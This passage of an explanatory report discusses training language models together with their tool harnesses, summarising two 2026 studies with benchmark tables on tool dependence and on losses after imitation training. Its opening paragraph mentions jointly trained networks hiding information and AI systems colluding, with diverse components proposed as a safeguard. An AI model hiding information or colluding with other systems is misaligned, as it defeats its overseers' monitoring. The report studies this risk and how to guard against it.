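The two networks hid information without being designed to. Drexler lists shared histories and shared objectives among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier, and joint training creates both. As a safeguard, he proposes using many systems with different knowledge and roles. A frozen component from another developer adds some of that diversity.

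### Tools that change along with the model

Coding agents show what developers can gain by changing the component too. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software while also improving its harness. Periodically, GPT-5.6 Sol studied the model's recent attempts and proposed new tools or *hooks* (automatic messages and checks). The researchers kept a proposal only if it improved the success rate or the share of attempts useful for training, and made neither worse.

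Training lasted two epochs. Freezing the tools after the first epoch made the final scores 2.0 to 4.6 points lower than letting them keep changing. One reason is that the model had started to run fewer tests on its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by making the tool that prepares the finished repair run related tests automatically. This helped the complete agent but moved part of the job from the model to the harness, so the same model might submit untested code in a harness without that feature.

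Tang and colleagues checked how much the trained model depended on its tools by putting it back in the basic harness. They also tried the final tools with a model that had trained only in the basic harness. The table shows the share of tasks solved in three sets of software repair tasks.

| Harness in training | Harness in test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
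| Basic | Basic | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Basic | Final tools | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Changing tools | Basic | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Changing tools | Final tools | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

Without the final tools, the model that had trained with them scored 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower on the three benchmarks. Most of the 7.7-point drop comes from the quality of the tools, because they also raised the other model's score on that benchmark by 5.3 points. The remaining 2.4 points are a better estimate of the benefit from the fit between the model and its tools. The estimates for the other two benchmarks are 2.8 and 2.4 points.

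In the basic harness, the model trained with changing tools did at least as well as the model trained only in that harness. Removing the tools therefore takes away their advantage but leaves no sign of lasting damage. An operator who had to remove them in an emergency would be no worse off than if the model had never had them.

The final tools were also reusable. When Tang and colleagues trained a new copy of the model from the start with those tools frozen, it scored within a point of the original on every benchmark. So the benefit came from finding better tools and didn't require the tools and the model to keep changing together. A developer could search for good tools during one training run, then freeze and test them before the next. These results come from a single base model with one training run per method, so differences of 2 or 3 points are uncertain. Tools suited to that model's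 weaknesses might also help another model less.

### Updating a model after its harness has adapted

Changing both sides can also make later updates riskier. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) first adapted a harness to Qwen3-Coder-30B on seven kinds of office, web and coding tasks. They then trained the model to imitate complete successful attempts by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the adapted harness. For comparison, they repeated the training in the original harness. The table gives average success rates.

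| Model | Original harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before imitation | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen, after imitation in that harness | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 84.4% | 93.6% |

Imitation raised the average score in the original harness but lowered the score on all seven tasks in the adapted one, by 4.2 to 29.9 points. Yu and colleagues also tried a Gemma model on one of the tasks, and its score fell from 55.6% to 41.1%.

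They conclude that the harness had adapted to Qwen's way of planning, and that imitation replaced that way of planning with one Qwen couldn't carry out. In one payroll task, the original model finished in 14 to 20 steps. After imitation, it produced the right result but opened the same file view 29 times and never submitted an answer.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the loss. Planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failures, while errors from missing knowledge fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.5%. But failures of all kinds became more common. Combining these shares with the average failure rates gives a rise in planning errors from almost none to about 5% of attempts, and in knowledge errors from about 10% to 16%. Planning errors therefore account for only about a third of the lost performance.

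Planning errors also increased after imitation in the original harness. The model succeeded so rarely there that it had few successes to lose, which could explain part of the difference between the two harnesses without any special fit between model and harness. The adapted harness also raised Gemini's score by 9 points on average, so a harness developed around one model can evidently suit a quite different one.

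A more limited form of training avoided the loss. Yu and colleagues had an expert model rewrite only the step where one of Qwen's own attempts went wrong, then trained Qwen on the corrected attempts. Its average in the adapted harness rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. That gain could be due to chance, but no task lost more than 0.6 points.
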